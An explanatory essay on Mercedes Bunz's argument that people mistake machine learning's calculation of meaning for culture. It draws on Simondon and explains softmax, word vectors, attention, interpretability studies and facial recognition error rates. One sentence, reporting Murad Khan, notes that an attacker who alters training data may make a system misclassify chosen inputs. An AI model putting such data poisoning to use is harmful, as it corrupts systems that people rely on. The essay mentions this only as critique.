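# Mercedes Bunz's "The Calculation of Meaning": machine learning, culture and understanding

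## The 2019 essay and the philosophy of technology behind it

Mercedes Bunz's *The calculation of meaning* is an essay about why people accepted artificial intelligence (AI) into daily life so quickly. It appeared in the journal *Culture, Theory and Critique* on 18 September 2019, with the subtitle "on the misunderstanding of new artificial intelligence as culture". The "new" AI is machine learning, in which engineers adjust a model to data instead of writing a program's rules by hand. By 2019 such systems were in everyday use, and some had taken over decisions that institutions used to make. Bunz suspects that people accepted them too early, and looks for the reason in the systems' ability to calculate meaning, which is to compute from patterns in data what a word, an image or another symbol stands for, or what should follow it. This work used to belong to culture, so people may take an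 AI system for something that already has a place in their world.

In the abstract, Bunz poses the central idea as a question, asking whether people mistake AI systems for what the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon called an aesthetic object, and so imagine that the systems are "integrated" into the world. Bunz then asks how else one might understand their integration. Later descriptions of the idea are firmer. The Goethe-Institut, which hosted Bunz's lecture on it in London in 2022, summed up the lecture's point as "a profound human misunderstanding of the culture of AI". The University of Amsterdam, announcing another talk, connected the concept with a practical worry, the use of AI without rigorous laboratory testing.

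Bunz is professor of digital culture and society at King's College London. She studied philosophy, art history and media studies in Berlin and Weimar and wrote a thesis on the history of the internet. With the curator Eva Jäger she leads the Creative AI Lab, a collaboration between King's and the Serpentine gallery in London, where researchers study the AI tools artists use and how machine learning changes the work of artists and curators. She returned to the theme of the 2019 essay in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things* (2026), an essay on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

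### Simondon's technical object

Simondon (1924–1989) taught psychology at the Sorbonne for twenty years and stayed out of the big intellectual quarrels of the time. Tenti (2023) writes in the encyclopedia entry *Gilbert Simondon* that philosophers began to reappraise his work only in the 1990s. The relevant book is *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), which grew out of one of his two doctoral theses.

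People usually sort machines by what they are for, and Simondon thinks this hides what the machines are. His example in the book's first chapter, *Genesis of the Technical Object*, is the word "engine", which covers steam engines, petrol engines, turbines and the spring in a clockwork toy or clock because all of them drive something. Yet a spring engine works more like a crossbow than like a steam engine, and an electric clock has more in common with a doorbell than with a clock that runs on weights. To know what a machine is, one has to see how it works and how it came to work that way, and Simondon calls a made thing considered in these terms a technical object. For him, the petrol engine is a whole line of development, from the first engines to those still to come, rather than any single engine.

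Simondon calls the direction of that development concretization. In an early, "abstract" engine, each part does one job at its point in the cycle and then has no effect on the others. He compares the parts to people who work together in turn without knowing one another. In a later, "concrete" engine, one part does several jobs and every part affects the rest. His best example is the cooling fins on a cylinder head. On the first engines, the fins were added from outside and only shed heat. On later engines, they also act as ribs that keep the head from bending under gas pressure. The ribs allow the metal to be thinner, which helps it shed heat. A single structure now provides both cooling and strength, and the head would lose its shape without the fins.

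This measure of progress has some odd results. A simple air-cooled engine with a magnetic flywheel is more concrete than an ordinary car engine, because the car's water pump and belt form a separate system that can fail on its own. The more concrete engine is also not better for every purpose. A 1910 car engine withstood heat that would damage a 1956 engine, and its magneto made it more independent. Fishermen could take a 1910 engine from a scrapped car and run it reliably in a boat.

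Bunz retells the story of the 1910 engine in "Technology", which she wrote in 2017 as an entry for a critical vocabulary and which also opens *Aesthetics of New AI* (2020), a reader by Bunz, Khan and colleagues. Her version differs slightly from Simondon's. In his first chapter, he connects the modern engine's valves, piston, combustion chamber and spark plug with each other, while Bunz connects the engine with the rest of the car and concludes that the newer engine runs better but depends more on its surroundings. Bunz's version is more useful for a question about AI and the world, since a system can be internally coherent and still fit badly where someone installs it. It also has support elsewhere in Simondon. In *Gilbert Simondon e Mikel Dufrenne sulla dimensione estetica degli oggetti tecnici*, Zoppis (2026) quotes a passage in which an invention helps to bring about the environment it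 needs, which existed only virtually before.

Simondon describes a technical kind of integration, in which an object and its environment come to work as one system. Bunz's second question, about understanding the integration of AI differently, could well lead to this idea, though the abstract doesn't answer it. The education researcher Elizabeth de Freitas has applied the idea to language models. In *Technics and Text*, de Freitas argues that their mimicry of human writing is not yet sufficiently concrete, because they lack so much of the setting in which people read, such as margin notes that nobody digitized or the tempo and breath with which different people read the same text. De Freitas also points out that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron in 1958, the year of Simondon's book. The perceptron, a five-ton ancestor of today's neural networks, learned to tell punch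 cards marked on the left from those marked on the right.

### The complaint about culture

Simondon wrote the book because he thought educated people rarely looked at machines this way. By "culture" he means the stock of meanings, values and norms through which a group regulates its life. In the introduction he complains that people include works of art in that stock but exclude machines, which they treat as having a use but no meaning. The same people contradict this view when they talk of machines as robots with hostile intentions. He remarks that educated people, who would never think the figures in a painting have an inner life, speak of machines that threaten mankind as if they had souls. He considers the robot a pure fiction, "no more a machine than a statue is a living being".

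Simondon argued that alienation in the modern world comes from ignorance of machines, not from the machines themselves, and that the remedy is education. He wanted children to learn what self-regulation is as they learn theorems in mathematics, and he wanted a new profession, the "mechanologist", alongside the psychologist and the sociologist. He also disagreed with the admirers of technology, who considered full automation the height of perfection. He thought a good machine keeps a "margin of indetermination", some room to respond to information from outside, and needs people as an orchestra needs a conductor. His examples include the calculating machines of the 1950s, which could work out cube roots or translate a simple text with a small vocabulary. He explained both abilities by the programming of circuits and saw no special puzzle in translation.

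Simondon's complaint was that his contemporaries kept machines out of the world of meaning, whereas Bunz asks whether people have let AI in too easily. The two worries are compatible, since in both cases people judge a machine without studying how it works. But Simondon's work doesn't support reading the 2019 essay as a call to keep AI out of culture, because his aim was to bring technology into culture.

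### The aesthetic object

Only the third and most speculative part of the book makes clear what an aesthetic object is. Simondon (English translation, 2011) starts there from an imagined first state, a "magical" unity of people and world in which nobody yet separated subjects from objects. The world was already structured by key points, such as a mountain summit, the heart of a forest or the day on which an undertaking begins. These concentrated the power of everything around them, and people dealt with the world through them.

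This unity then splits into technics, meaning technical thought and practice, and religion. Simondon describes the split with two terms from the psychology of perception, the figure and the ground it stands out from. Technics keeps the figures, frees them from their places and turns them into tools that work anywhere, while religion keeps the ground, the diffuse powers, and attaches them to gods and priests. A lighthouse on a promontory shows technics at an early stage, when builders still improve a spot that nature has already made prominent. The builders of a watchtower on a plain go further by creating the vantage point themselves, and a portable tool is not tied to any place.

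Simondon places aesthetic thought between technics and religion, where it preserves the memory of the lost unity and searches for a new one. An aesthetic object, which need not be a work of art, is a thing that people experience as belonging to its place in the natural and human world. Salfner's (2024) master's thesis, *Entfremdung, Ästhetik und Technik bei Gilbert Simondon und Theodor W. Adorno*, collects the examples. A power line is beautiful where it spans a valley, and a train is beautiful when it comes out of a tunnel. The rows of a telephone exchange are beautiful because their lamps trace the calls of a great many people from moment to moment, although the exchange could stand anywhere. The exchange is the example closest to software. It means that an object with no special site in the landscape can still belong through its place in human life, and an AI system could in principle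 belong in the same way.

Salfner stresses that Simondon contrasts integration with imitation. For Simondon, a statue becomes an aesthetic object through its position before a temple, and its resemblance to a human being matters much less. By that standard, a program does not gain a place in the world merely by producing sentences like those people write.

Salfner admits that nobody will find evidence of a moment when prehistoric thought split in two. I think Bunz's question can do without that story, as long as the distinction between a thing that fits its surroundings and a thing that works anywhere is sound. But that distinction is rather imprecise. Simondon also calls a lyre an aesthetic object, and Salfner wonders what the category still explains if it includes the instruments as well as the works. In Tenti's account, aesthetics in the modern age promises to make the world whole again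 and never manages it. If so, even a real aesthetic object is only partly integrated, and the contrast with AI becomes one of degree.

### Technology with a logic of its own

Bunz set out the general view of technology behind the later essay in her 2017 entry. "Technologies make worlds appear," she writes at the start, adding that the new worlds are different but not necessarily better. She first cites the critic Walter Benjamin, who saw in 1936 that photography and cinema could help fascists manipulate the masses or help the masses understand their own situation, depending on how these media were used. He called technical revolutions "fracture points", at which political tendencies come to the surface. In *A Cyborg Manifesto*, the theorist Donna Haraway was similarly interested in technology because of the worldwide changes in social relations that accompany it.

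Benjamin and Haraway support the claim that technology unsettles an existing order. Bunz also makes a stronger claim, drawing on Hannah Arendt and Simondon, that technology follows a logic of its own, "alien" to the people who invented it. In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt objected to judging machines only by the service or disservice they do to people, because a tool relates first to the object it is made to produce. (A loom, one might say, has to suit thread and cloth before it suits the weaver.) Simondon's example of engines shows how such relations drive development from one model to the next. Martin Heidegger, by contrast, held that the essence of technology is nothing technological, and Bunz thinks he may have sent philosophers in the wrong direction, away from the machines.

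She also argues that even in the digital economy nobody can foresee "the next big thing". This argument is weaker than the others, because fashions and share prices are just as hard to foresee and they come only from human wishes. The case from Arendt and Simondon is better because it rests on a constraint. Whatever the designer wants, the fins have to cool the cylinder and the head has to hold.

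Another Simondon scholar, Voss, raises a different objection. De Freitas reports Voss's worry that readers use Simondon to celebrate the inner workings of technology and forget the economic forces that shape it. De Freitas finds this criticism unfair if it means that one should stop studying algorithms closely. Bunz gives her own answer, using the example of the mobile phone. If employees feel they must be available at the weekend, she blames the boss who wants them available rather than the phone. The same phone lets someone be there from a distance for a child, an old parent or a friend who needs care. Technology opens possibilities that nobody planned, and people then decide, often in their own interest, how to use them. An institution that hands its decisions to an AI system has also made such a choice and can reverse it.

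### Cultural technique

Readers who know German media theory may want to call the calculation of meaning a cultural technique, meaning a practice such as writing or counting whose operations produce the distinctions a culture relies on. A calendar, for instance, helps create holidays as well as record them, because without some way of marking days there would be no holidays to keep. The term is absent from the abstract of the 2019 essay, from the 2017 entry and from Bunz's summary of the 2026 essay, so it is best treated as a reader's description of the argument. Simondon came close to the idea of a cultural technique in *Culture and technics* (1965), where he observed that the notion of culture comes from a technique, cultivation, in which people act on the surroundings of a living thing more than on the living thing itself.

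The description fits, but it also raises doubts about the idea that AI has brought calculation into a sphere where it was absent. Someone who adds up a column of figures on paper manipulates marks by rule and need not think about what they count. People have handled signs in this way for thousands of years, and the practice belongs to culture as much as poetry does. Machine learning would then be new because it extends this rule-bound handling to ordinary words and pictures, which had always seemed to require someone to understand them first.

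## How machine learning calculates meaning

Words and pictures were hard to handle this way for a long time because they are ambiguous. In *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, a 2022 essay on left-wing critiques of AI, the international relations scholar Claudia Aradau and Bunz describe how that changed. Older programs struggled to determine what a sentence means or what a picture shows. With deep neural networks, programmers build a network of connected nodes, run large amounts of data through it and infer a model from the correlations. This made the meaning of symbols calculable, though not without errors. People still put the programs to use, for jobs from suggesting words on a phone to recognizing faces for the London police.

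In the older approach, as the technology critic who writes as tante recalls in *Artificial Saviors*, researchers stored statements such as "all humans die" and hoped to derive the rest by logic. Natural language was too inconsistent for this to work. Although tax law is among the most orderly uses of language, even a 1987 plan to express the Canadian income tax in a logic programming language failed.

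### Scores and labels

In classification, the simplest case, a program assigns one label from a fixed list to each input. Suppose engineers want to sort photographs into cats, foxes and dogs. Each photograph enters a neural network as numbers that describe its pixels. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results on. The last layer produces a score for each label. To train the network, the engineers run labelled photographs through it, and after each batch a procedure changes the weights slightly so that the correct labels score higher.

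A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score for label i, the probability of that label is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the three values add up to 1. Say a photograph gets 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "fox" and 0.1 for "dog". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21 before rounding. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the program returns "cat".

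The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Adding five to every score would leave them unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. The 0.66 is therefore the probability of "cat" relative only to "fox" and "dog". A photograph of a teapot would also get three probabilities that add up to 1, because "teapot" is not one of the labels. A probability of 0.66 also doesn't guarantee that the program is right two times out of three, so engineers have to check this on new photographs.

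People write the list of labels and usually decide which label each training picture gets. Aradau and Bunz stress that there is a lot of this sorting, and that millions of workers, mostly in the Global South, do it for little pay. When the program classifies a new picture, it extends a connection between pictures and words that people have already made.

### Words as positions

Text does not need such labels. In the 1950s linguists noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear near the same words, for instance "eye" and "examined". One of them, Zellig Harris, suggested that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds roughly to the difference in their surroundings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain the idea in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious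 with garlic and superb over rice, will probably guess that it is a leafy green like spinach. Distributional semantics is the method of representing a word's meaning by the words that appear around it. Bunz refers to this method in the summary of her 2026 essay when she writes that language models calculate meaning from "distributed semantics", by analyzing form alone.

An invented example with small numbers shows the calculation. Someone counts how often three words occur near "hospital" and near "engine" in a collection of texts:

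| Word | Near "hospital" | Near "engine" |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 8 | 1 |
| nurse | 7 | 1 |
| mechanic | 1 | 9 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that one can draw as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. To calculate it, one multiplies the matching entries, adds the products and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

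cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂) / (length of v × length of w)

For "doctor" and "nurse", the numerator is 8 × 7 + 1 × 1 = 57. The lengths are √65 and √50, whose product is 57.01, so the similarity is about 1.00. For "doctor" and "mechanic", the numerator is 8 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 17 and the product of the lengths is 73.01, so the similarity is 0.23. Without dividing by the lengths, common words would look similar to everything because their counts are high.

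"Doctor" and "nurse" have a similarity of 1.00 because two columns are too few to separate them. Real systems use thousands, but even three can separate some words. With counts from Wikipedia for "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get a similarity of 0.996 for "digital" and "information" but 0.018 for "cherry" and "information". Opposites such as "hard" and "easy" are more difficult to separate because they can appear in otherwise identical sentences, for example about a decision.

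Counting produces very long vectors that are mostly zeros. Word2vec, a program from 2013, learns shorter ones by prediction. It starts with a vector of random numbers for each word. Where "apricot" appears next to "jam" in the text, the program moves their vectors closer together and moves "apricot" away from a few randomly chosen words, such as "Tolstoy". After many of these shifts, words with similar neighbours have similar vectors. The neighbouring words in the text serve as the right answers, so nobody has to label anything.

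People still make choices that affect the result, such as how many neighbouring words the program takes into account. When the researchers Levy and Goldberg used two words on either side, the words most similar to "Hogwarts", Harry Potter's school, were other fictional schools. When they used five, the most similar words were "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". Depending on this setting, "similar" can mean being the same sort of thing or belonging to the same story.

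This history also makes Aradau and Bunz's account seem slightly too simple. In 1957 the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues were already describing words with three ratings, for how pleasant they are, how intense they are and how much control they suggest. On such scales, "heartbreak" is the point (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). Some of a word's meaning could therefore be calculated long before deep neural networks. But people had to choose Osgood's scales and rate the words, whereas word2vec learns its dimensions from text, and nobody can say what any single dimension stands for.

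### Words in context

Word2vec gives each word a single vector, so "mouse" has the same one whether it means the animal or the device. The transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the need for this with a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired" or "because it was too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first version and the road in the second.

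A language model processes text from left to right, so at the word "it" the deciding word hasn't come yet. The network starts with a stored vector for "it" and adds information about the word's position. It then compares this vector with those of all the earlier words and gives each a score for relevance. In this sentence "chicken" and "road" would both score high. Softmax, the same function as in the photograph example, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The network mixes the earlier vectors in these proportions and adds the mixture to the vector for "it", which now contains information about both "chicken" and "road". When the network reaches "wide", it can add information from "it" and "road" to that word's vector in the same way.

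This mechanism is called attention. The model runs several such comparisons in parallel, and training may adapt one to grammar and another to topic, for example. A small network then processes each vector separately. These steps repeat in every layer of the model, which may have from a dozen to a hundred or more layers. Training sets all the weights that govern the comparisons.

The network uses the last vector to predict what follows. It computes a score for every item in its vocabulary, which consists of words and parts of words, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities too. In the 2026 edition of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin give the example "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the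 calculation. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.

Training again takes the right answers from the text, by comparing each prediction with the word that actually comes next. Models can learn a surprising amount this way. Predicting "flowers" after a list of roses, dahlias and peonies requires something like a category, and predicting "2" after "the square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic. Models can also learn prejudice, for example from sentences in which a professor is always "he". Jurafsky and Martin think that contact with the world, or with images, can make models more powerful still, but that text alone is remarkably useful. Bunz's 2026 essay is about the first generation of transformer models, and the phrase "form alone" describes those better than later models that also learn from pictures.

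### What the vectors capture

A program could in principle predict words quite well by storing a huge number of phrases. Translation is a good test of whether a program does more than that, because two sentences in different languages can mean the same thing but share almost no words.

Google's engineers came across this question in 2016, a year before the transformer appeared. Google Translate then covered 103 languages, and translating between every pair separately would have required thousands of systems. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained one network on several pairs at once, marking the start of each sentence with the target language. One of their networks learned from translations of Portuguese into English and English into Spanish, but had no examples pairing Portuguese with Spanish. The engineers then used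 it to translate Portuguese into Spanish.

The researchers measured the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. The network scored 21.62, and a second one, which had learned both pairs in both directions, scored 24.75. A network trained directly on Portuguese and Spanish scored 31.50. Translating into English first and then into Spanish was nearly as good, at 30.91. Portuguese and Spanish are closely related, which must have helped. Between Spanish and Japanese, translating directly without training on that pair scored 9.14, while translating through English scored 18.00.

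Google's older program, which translated phrase by phrase and had no deep network, scored 28.99 for Portuguese to Spanish through English, only two points below the neural system. At least for this pair, the "paradigm shift" that Aradau and Bunz describe improved a system that already worked.

To find out what the networks had in common across languages, Johnson and colleagues took 74 sentences in English, Japanese and Korean. They had a network translate each version into the other two languages and plotted the 9,978 vectors it computed in the process. Vectors for sentences with the same meaning mostly lay together, whatever the language. For example, all the versions of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere formed one cluster. In Google's announcement, *Zero-Shot Translation with Google’s Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Schuster, Johnson and Thorat (2016) called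 this a sign of an "interlingua", a common representation between languages. tante objected that they had presented a statistical phenomenon, which experts on the three languages ought to study, as a miraculous step towards an ideal language.

The engineers' paper is more cautious than the announcement. In a network for Portuguese, English and Spanish, many of the untrained translations lay in a separate region, and these tended to be poorer. Translations also tended to score lower the further they lay from their trained counterparts (correlation −0.42). This suggests that the network shared some of its representation between languages and translated worse where it didn't.

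To show that a network uses what its languages share, researchers have to change something inside it and watch the output, because a plot of clusters can't show this. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this at the AI company Anthropic with its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a substitute that imitates the model with 30 million "features", units that often respond to something people can recognize, such as a word, a topic or a language. Then they gave the model an unfinished sentence that called for the opposite of "small", in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions.

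The researchers found separate groups of features for the idea of an opposite, for smallness and for the language, and they could replace each group without disturbing the others. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English sentence, the model gave a synonym of "small" in French and Chinese as well as in English. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as usual for this to work. When the researchers replaced "small" with "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer.

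Lindsey and colleagues also compared paragraphs on many subjects with their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of features active in both texts by the number active in at least one. The overlap was low in the first and last layers, where the model handles the words of a particular language, and higher in the middle. It was also higher than in a smaller model, most noticeably between English and Chinese. English was still privileged, because the shared features for "large" had stronger connections to the English word than to the others. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, a 2025 study of models trained on different mixtures of languages, shared representations appeared even where no language was dominant. This makes it less likely that the model Lindsey and colleagues studied simply works in English and translates.

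These experiments are better evidence than Google's plot, but they cover only a few chosen cases. The researchers estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the sentences they try. The substitute also doesn't explain attention, which the step from "small" to "large" seems to depend on. The researchers can swap parts of the calculation but can only partly see how those parts are combined.

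Simondon asked anyone who judges a technical object to know how it works, and knowing how machine learning works shows that Bunz's phrase "the calculation of meaning" covers rather different results. A label such as "cat" is closest to what people ordinarily call the meaning of a picture, but people supplied the labels. A vector gives a word's position among other words. A likely continuation of a text is further still from meaning in the ordinary sense, although the network may need to represent a good deal of meaning to find it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes another of Anthropic's cases, in which connections between features matched those between a disorder of pregnancy and its symptoms. Even then, a high probability doesn't establish that the patient has the disorder. The calculation alone also doesn't explain what connects words to things in the world,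 and *What Large Language Models Know* accordingly calls the distributional hypothesis "a nonreferential approach to meaning".

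## Why calculated meaning may be mistaken for culture

People who use a machine learning system rarely see which of these results they are getting. A label, a translation and a suggested reply all reach them as words, and they are used to words from someone who means something. Bunz's argument of 2019 concerns this situation. It has five steps:

1. Handling meaning has traditionally been the work of culture.
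2. AI systems can now calculate meaning, so they do some of this work.
3. People therefore take the systems for aesthetic objects, things that belong where they are.
4. The systems then seem integrated into the world, although they are not.
5. Institutions adopt them without the scrutiny that a new technical object needs.

Bunz asserts the first two steps and poses the next two as a question. She also calls the acceptance of AI "premature". Aradau and Bunz give a reason for that judgement in the 2022 essay, where they object that institutions often use programs that nobody has independently reviewed or tested.

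The weakest step in the argument is from doing a cultural task to looking like an aesthetic object. A spellchecker handles words too, yet hardly anyone feels that it belongs in the world as a statue belongs before its temple. Perhaps newer systems seem different because they cope with ambiguity, which used to require a reader. A simpler explanation may be that people trust a system because it sounds like a person. But mistaking a program for a person is different from mistaking it for a thing that belongs where it is. For example, people trust the old lift at work without imagining that anyone is inside it.

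An experiment could separate the two mistakes. Researchers would give three groups of people the same advice, with the same errors, and change only the presentation. One group would get it from a named assistant that says "I", another from a plain table produced by a new program, and the third from the same table, produced by a program described as a long-standing part of the office routine. If people followed wrong advice more often when it came from the assistant, human likeness would increase reliance even though accuracy was the same. Bunz's idea predicts that people would also rely too much on a program just because it seemed to be an established part of the routine.

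Bunz's essay dates from 2019, when many AI systems sorted pictures or suggested the next word on a phone, and never held a conversation. *Computational hermeneutics*, a 2026 paper by Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, including Bunz, cites research in which people read a language model's behaviour as social, for instance as building a relationship, only after several exchanges. If people accept AI because it feels like human company, this explains the success of chatbots better than that of the systems Bunz was writing about.

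### A different kind of integration

Bunz also asks how else one might understand the integration of AI, and her other texts partly answer this. In the 2017 entry on technology, which she and colleagues reprinted, she cites two theorists who study how computers differ from people. Luciana Parisi uses Chaitin's constant, a number that exists but that no program can compute, to study the limits of calculation. Benjamin Bratton objects to the phrase "just tools" and counts computers as users alongside human beings. Bunz replies that we shouldn't think of them as "just subjects" either, and admits that philosophers are badly equipped to think about anything in between. Simondon had already complained about both errors, treating machines as useful but meaningless and imagining robots with souls.

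Bunz calls technology "alien", and the word reappears in the title of a later essay that the University of Amsterdam mentions, *Error is No Exception: On the Alien Intelligence of Machine Learning*. The title is plausible given how a classifier works. When an ordinary program goes wrong, a programmer can often find the faulty line and fix it. A classifier that labels a teapot "cat" does the same multiplications and additions as when it labels a cat correctly, so there is no faulty line to find. Engineers can reduce the number of such errors, but they have to use tests to estimate how many will remain.

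Murad Khan, a contributor to the reader by Bunz and colleagues, makes a similar point with a comparison from Matteo Pasquinelli and Vladan Joler. They liken machine learning to a lens that magnifies patterns in data but, like any real lens, has flaws that distort them. Khan adds that an attacker can exploit these distortions and, by altering the training data, may be able to make the system misclassify whatever they choose.

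If error is normal, it makes sense to test a system rigorously before using it, as the Amsterdam announcement suggests. But the announcement refers to laboratory tests, and Simondon's engines show why these are not enough. The car engine of 1956 would have passed any test in its car and still done badly in a fishing boat. Laboratory tests can show how often a program errs on the laboratory's pictures, but one has to test it in the place where it will be used to find out whether it works with the light, staff and public there.

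Bunz is still open to AI in cultural life. In the lecture at the Goethe-Institut in November 2022, she used works by artists such as Stephanie Dinkins and Allison Parrish to explore how AI systems make sense of symbols, and suggested that their intelligence, though not human, could assist people and transform culture. The lecture was released two months later as a podcast, *The Culture of Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2022 Bunz gave the opening talk at a museum conference in Karlsruhe. According to the programme, the Badisches Landesmuseum's *Cultures of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she drew on the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan to describe AI systems as tools that provide "new forms of cultural intelligence". She also asked who decides how companies and researchers direct the development of these systems, and what part cultural institutions could play.

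The talk became a chapter in the collection *AI in Museums* (2023). In their *Introduction* to the book, Bernhardt and Thiel report that Bunz prefers the term "machine intelligence" because there are so many misconceptions about AI. She recommends that museums use machine learning to find new connections in their collections, much as the literary scholar Franco Moretti used "distant reading" to study more books than anyone could read. She also calls for a "critical technical practice", a term from the computer scientist Phil Agre, in which different groups work together and engage with AI's own logics and "error cultures".

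These texts come closest to a positive account of integration in the idea that a system fits into an institution when the people there know how it goes wrong and arrange their work accordingly. Bernhardt and Thiel are more dismissive of AI than Bunz. They write that its results look intelligent but aren't, and they contrast its probabilities with culture, where people negotiate meaning and ambivalence. Bunz prefers a term which implies that the machine has an intelligence of its own, but one unlike ours.

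### Facial recognition in London

Aradau and Bunz mention the use of live facial recognition by the Metropolitan Police, London's main police force. Cameras film people in the street, and a neural network turns each face into a vector. The program compares this vector with those of the faces on a watchlist. If the similarity is above a set threshold, the program alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. The force also uses a retrospective version, in which officers search for a face taken from existing footage.

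The 2019 argument fits this case only in part. Aradau and Bunz describe recognizing what a picture shows as a calculation of meaning, and a program that matches faces does something similar. But it calculates only that two pictures probably show the same person. The police supply the rest of the meaning when they put someone on the list. It is even harder to find anyone who takes the system for an aesthetic object. A passer-by who notices the cameras may well feel that they don't belong in the street.

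The final step, early adoption with too little scrutiny, can happen here without the earlier ones. A police force can adopt the system because it finds wanted people, and ask little else about it. Simondon criticized this habit when he objected to sorting engines by their use. The force then sees the system as a familiar tool, a faster version of an officer with a sheet of photographs, rather than as a part of culture.

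The case still shows how much a rigorous test has to cover. Suppose 100,000 people walk past the cameras and the program raises 50 alerts, of which 10 are false. The false alerts amount to 0.01 per cent of the passers-by and 20 per cent of the alerts. Both figures are correct, but a pedestrian who wants to know the risk of a false alert needs the lower one, while an officer who has just received an alert needs the higher one. Neither includes the wanted people the program missed. Raising the threshold would generally produce fewer false alerts and more misses.

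An average can also hide a difference between groups. If 20,000 of the passers-by are Black and 5 of the 10 false alerts concern them, their false alert rate is 0.025 per cent. For the other 80,000 people it is about 0.006 per cent, a quarter of that. With only ten false alerts, such a gap could arise by chance, so testers would need far more faces to draw a conclusion.

Aradau and Bunz give reasons to look for such differences. "Faces in the Wild", a collection of pictures that researchers long treated as a standard test for facial recognition, is 70 per cent male and 80 per cent white, so a program can do well on it and still fail for many other people. Aradau and Bunz also recall that the video service Zoom kept removing a professor's head along with the real background, because its software did not detect the face of someone who wasn't white. In other applications, leaving race out of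 the data doesn't solve the problem, because a model can use substitutes such as postcodes or education.

But Aradau and Bunz don't think better accuracy is enough. A system that recognizes Black faces as reliably as white ones also allows the police to watch Black people more effectively. They cite the theorist Ramon Amaro, who argues that improving such systems confirms the categories they use to sort people. On this view, an institution could test a system thoroughly, find few errors and still be wrong to use it. Neither the call for testing nor the idea that people mistake AI for culture addresses that possibility.

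### Who gains from early adoption

Aradau and Bunz themselves attribute AI's rapid spread mostly to profit and power. They borrow the phrase "apparatus of domination" from the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who argued that ruling interests shape how technology is built as well as how it is used. In their account, AI strengthens the existing distribution of power. The promise of profit brings in capital, and companies race for patents. IBM held the most at the time, with over 5,538. Rivalry between states adds to the pressure. A US commission on AI and national security mentioned China 604 times in a report of more than 700 pages.

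Profits from AI were modest at the time. Aradau and Bunz cite a 2021 McKinsey survey in which 27 per cent of more than 1,500 business respondents credited AI with up to 5 per cent of earnings before interest and taxes. Forecasters were meanwhile promising growth in the trillions. The gap between profits and forecasts leaves some room for Bunz's earlier explanation. When companies invest on a promise, it matters why they believe it, and a machine that seems to understand words and pictures is easier to believe in than one that visibly adds up numbers.

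The critique of labour connects the two explanations more closely. People who use the result don't see the poorly paid workers who label the training data. Aradau and Bunz cite an estimate that 17 per cent of workers on online platforms are migrants. Refugees among them face further obstacles, since PayPal doesn't operate in some countries and Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh can't legally buy a SIM card without official identification. The less anyone sees of this work, the more the meaning appears to come from the machine. Companies gain from that impression, so profit may be a cause of the misreading as well as a rival explanation.

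One could still try to find out whether the misreading matters more than profit and power. If the misreading drives adoption, one would expect institutions to take less care in testing a system that handles words or pictures than in testing an equally profitable one that handles, say, pipeline pressure readings. One would also expect managers to become more cautious once they are told how a classifier works. If profit and power are enough, neither the type of data nor explaining the classifier would make much difference. For the police, profit and power look like the stronger explanation, since a force has obvious reasons to want the system whatever it believes about meaning.

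Aradau and Bunz counter the idea that the left should abandon AI with the example of VFRAME, a project that the artist Adam Harvey founded to help human rights researchers. It works with an archive of digital material from conflict zones, including Syria, where the researchers wanted to show that someone had used RBK-250 cluster munitions against civilians. They couldn't pay experts to watch thousands of hours of video, and they wanted to spare people the distress. Harvey and colleagues therefore trained a model to flag the munitions. Real pictures are rare, so the group built 3D models of the munitions, placed them in simulated war zones and produced thousands of realistic training images. Collaborators and friends drew boxes around the munitions in real footage, which the group used to check the trained model.

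VFRAME comes close to the integration Bunz seems to have in mind. Its makers know where the data came from, test the model on the kind of material it will be used on, and have a purpose they can defend in public. Policing uses much the same technique, a network that searches video for something on a list, but the two differ in who chose the list and who can check the results.

Aradau and Bunz also object to warnings of a future AI catastrophe, such as Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). In their view, such books bring a "much-needed distrust" but deter people from engaging with AI in the present. While critics focused on a machine that might one day take over, real systems developed undisturbed, at least for a while.

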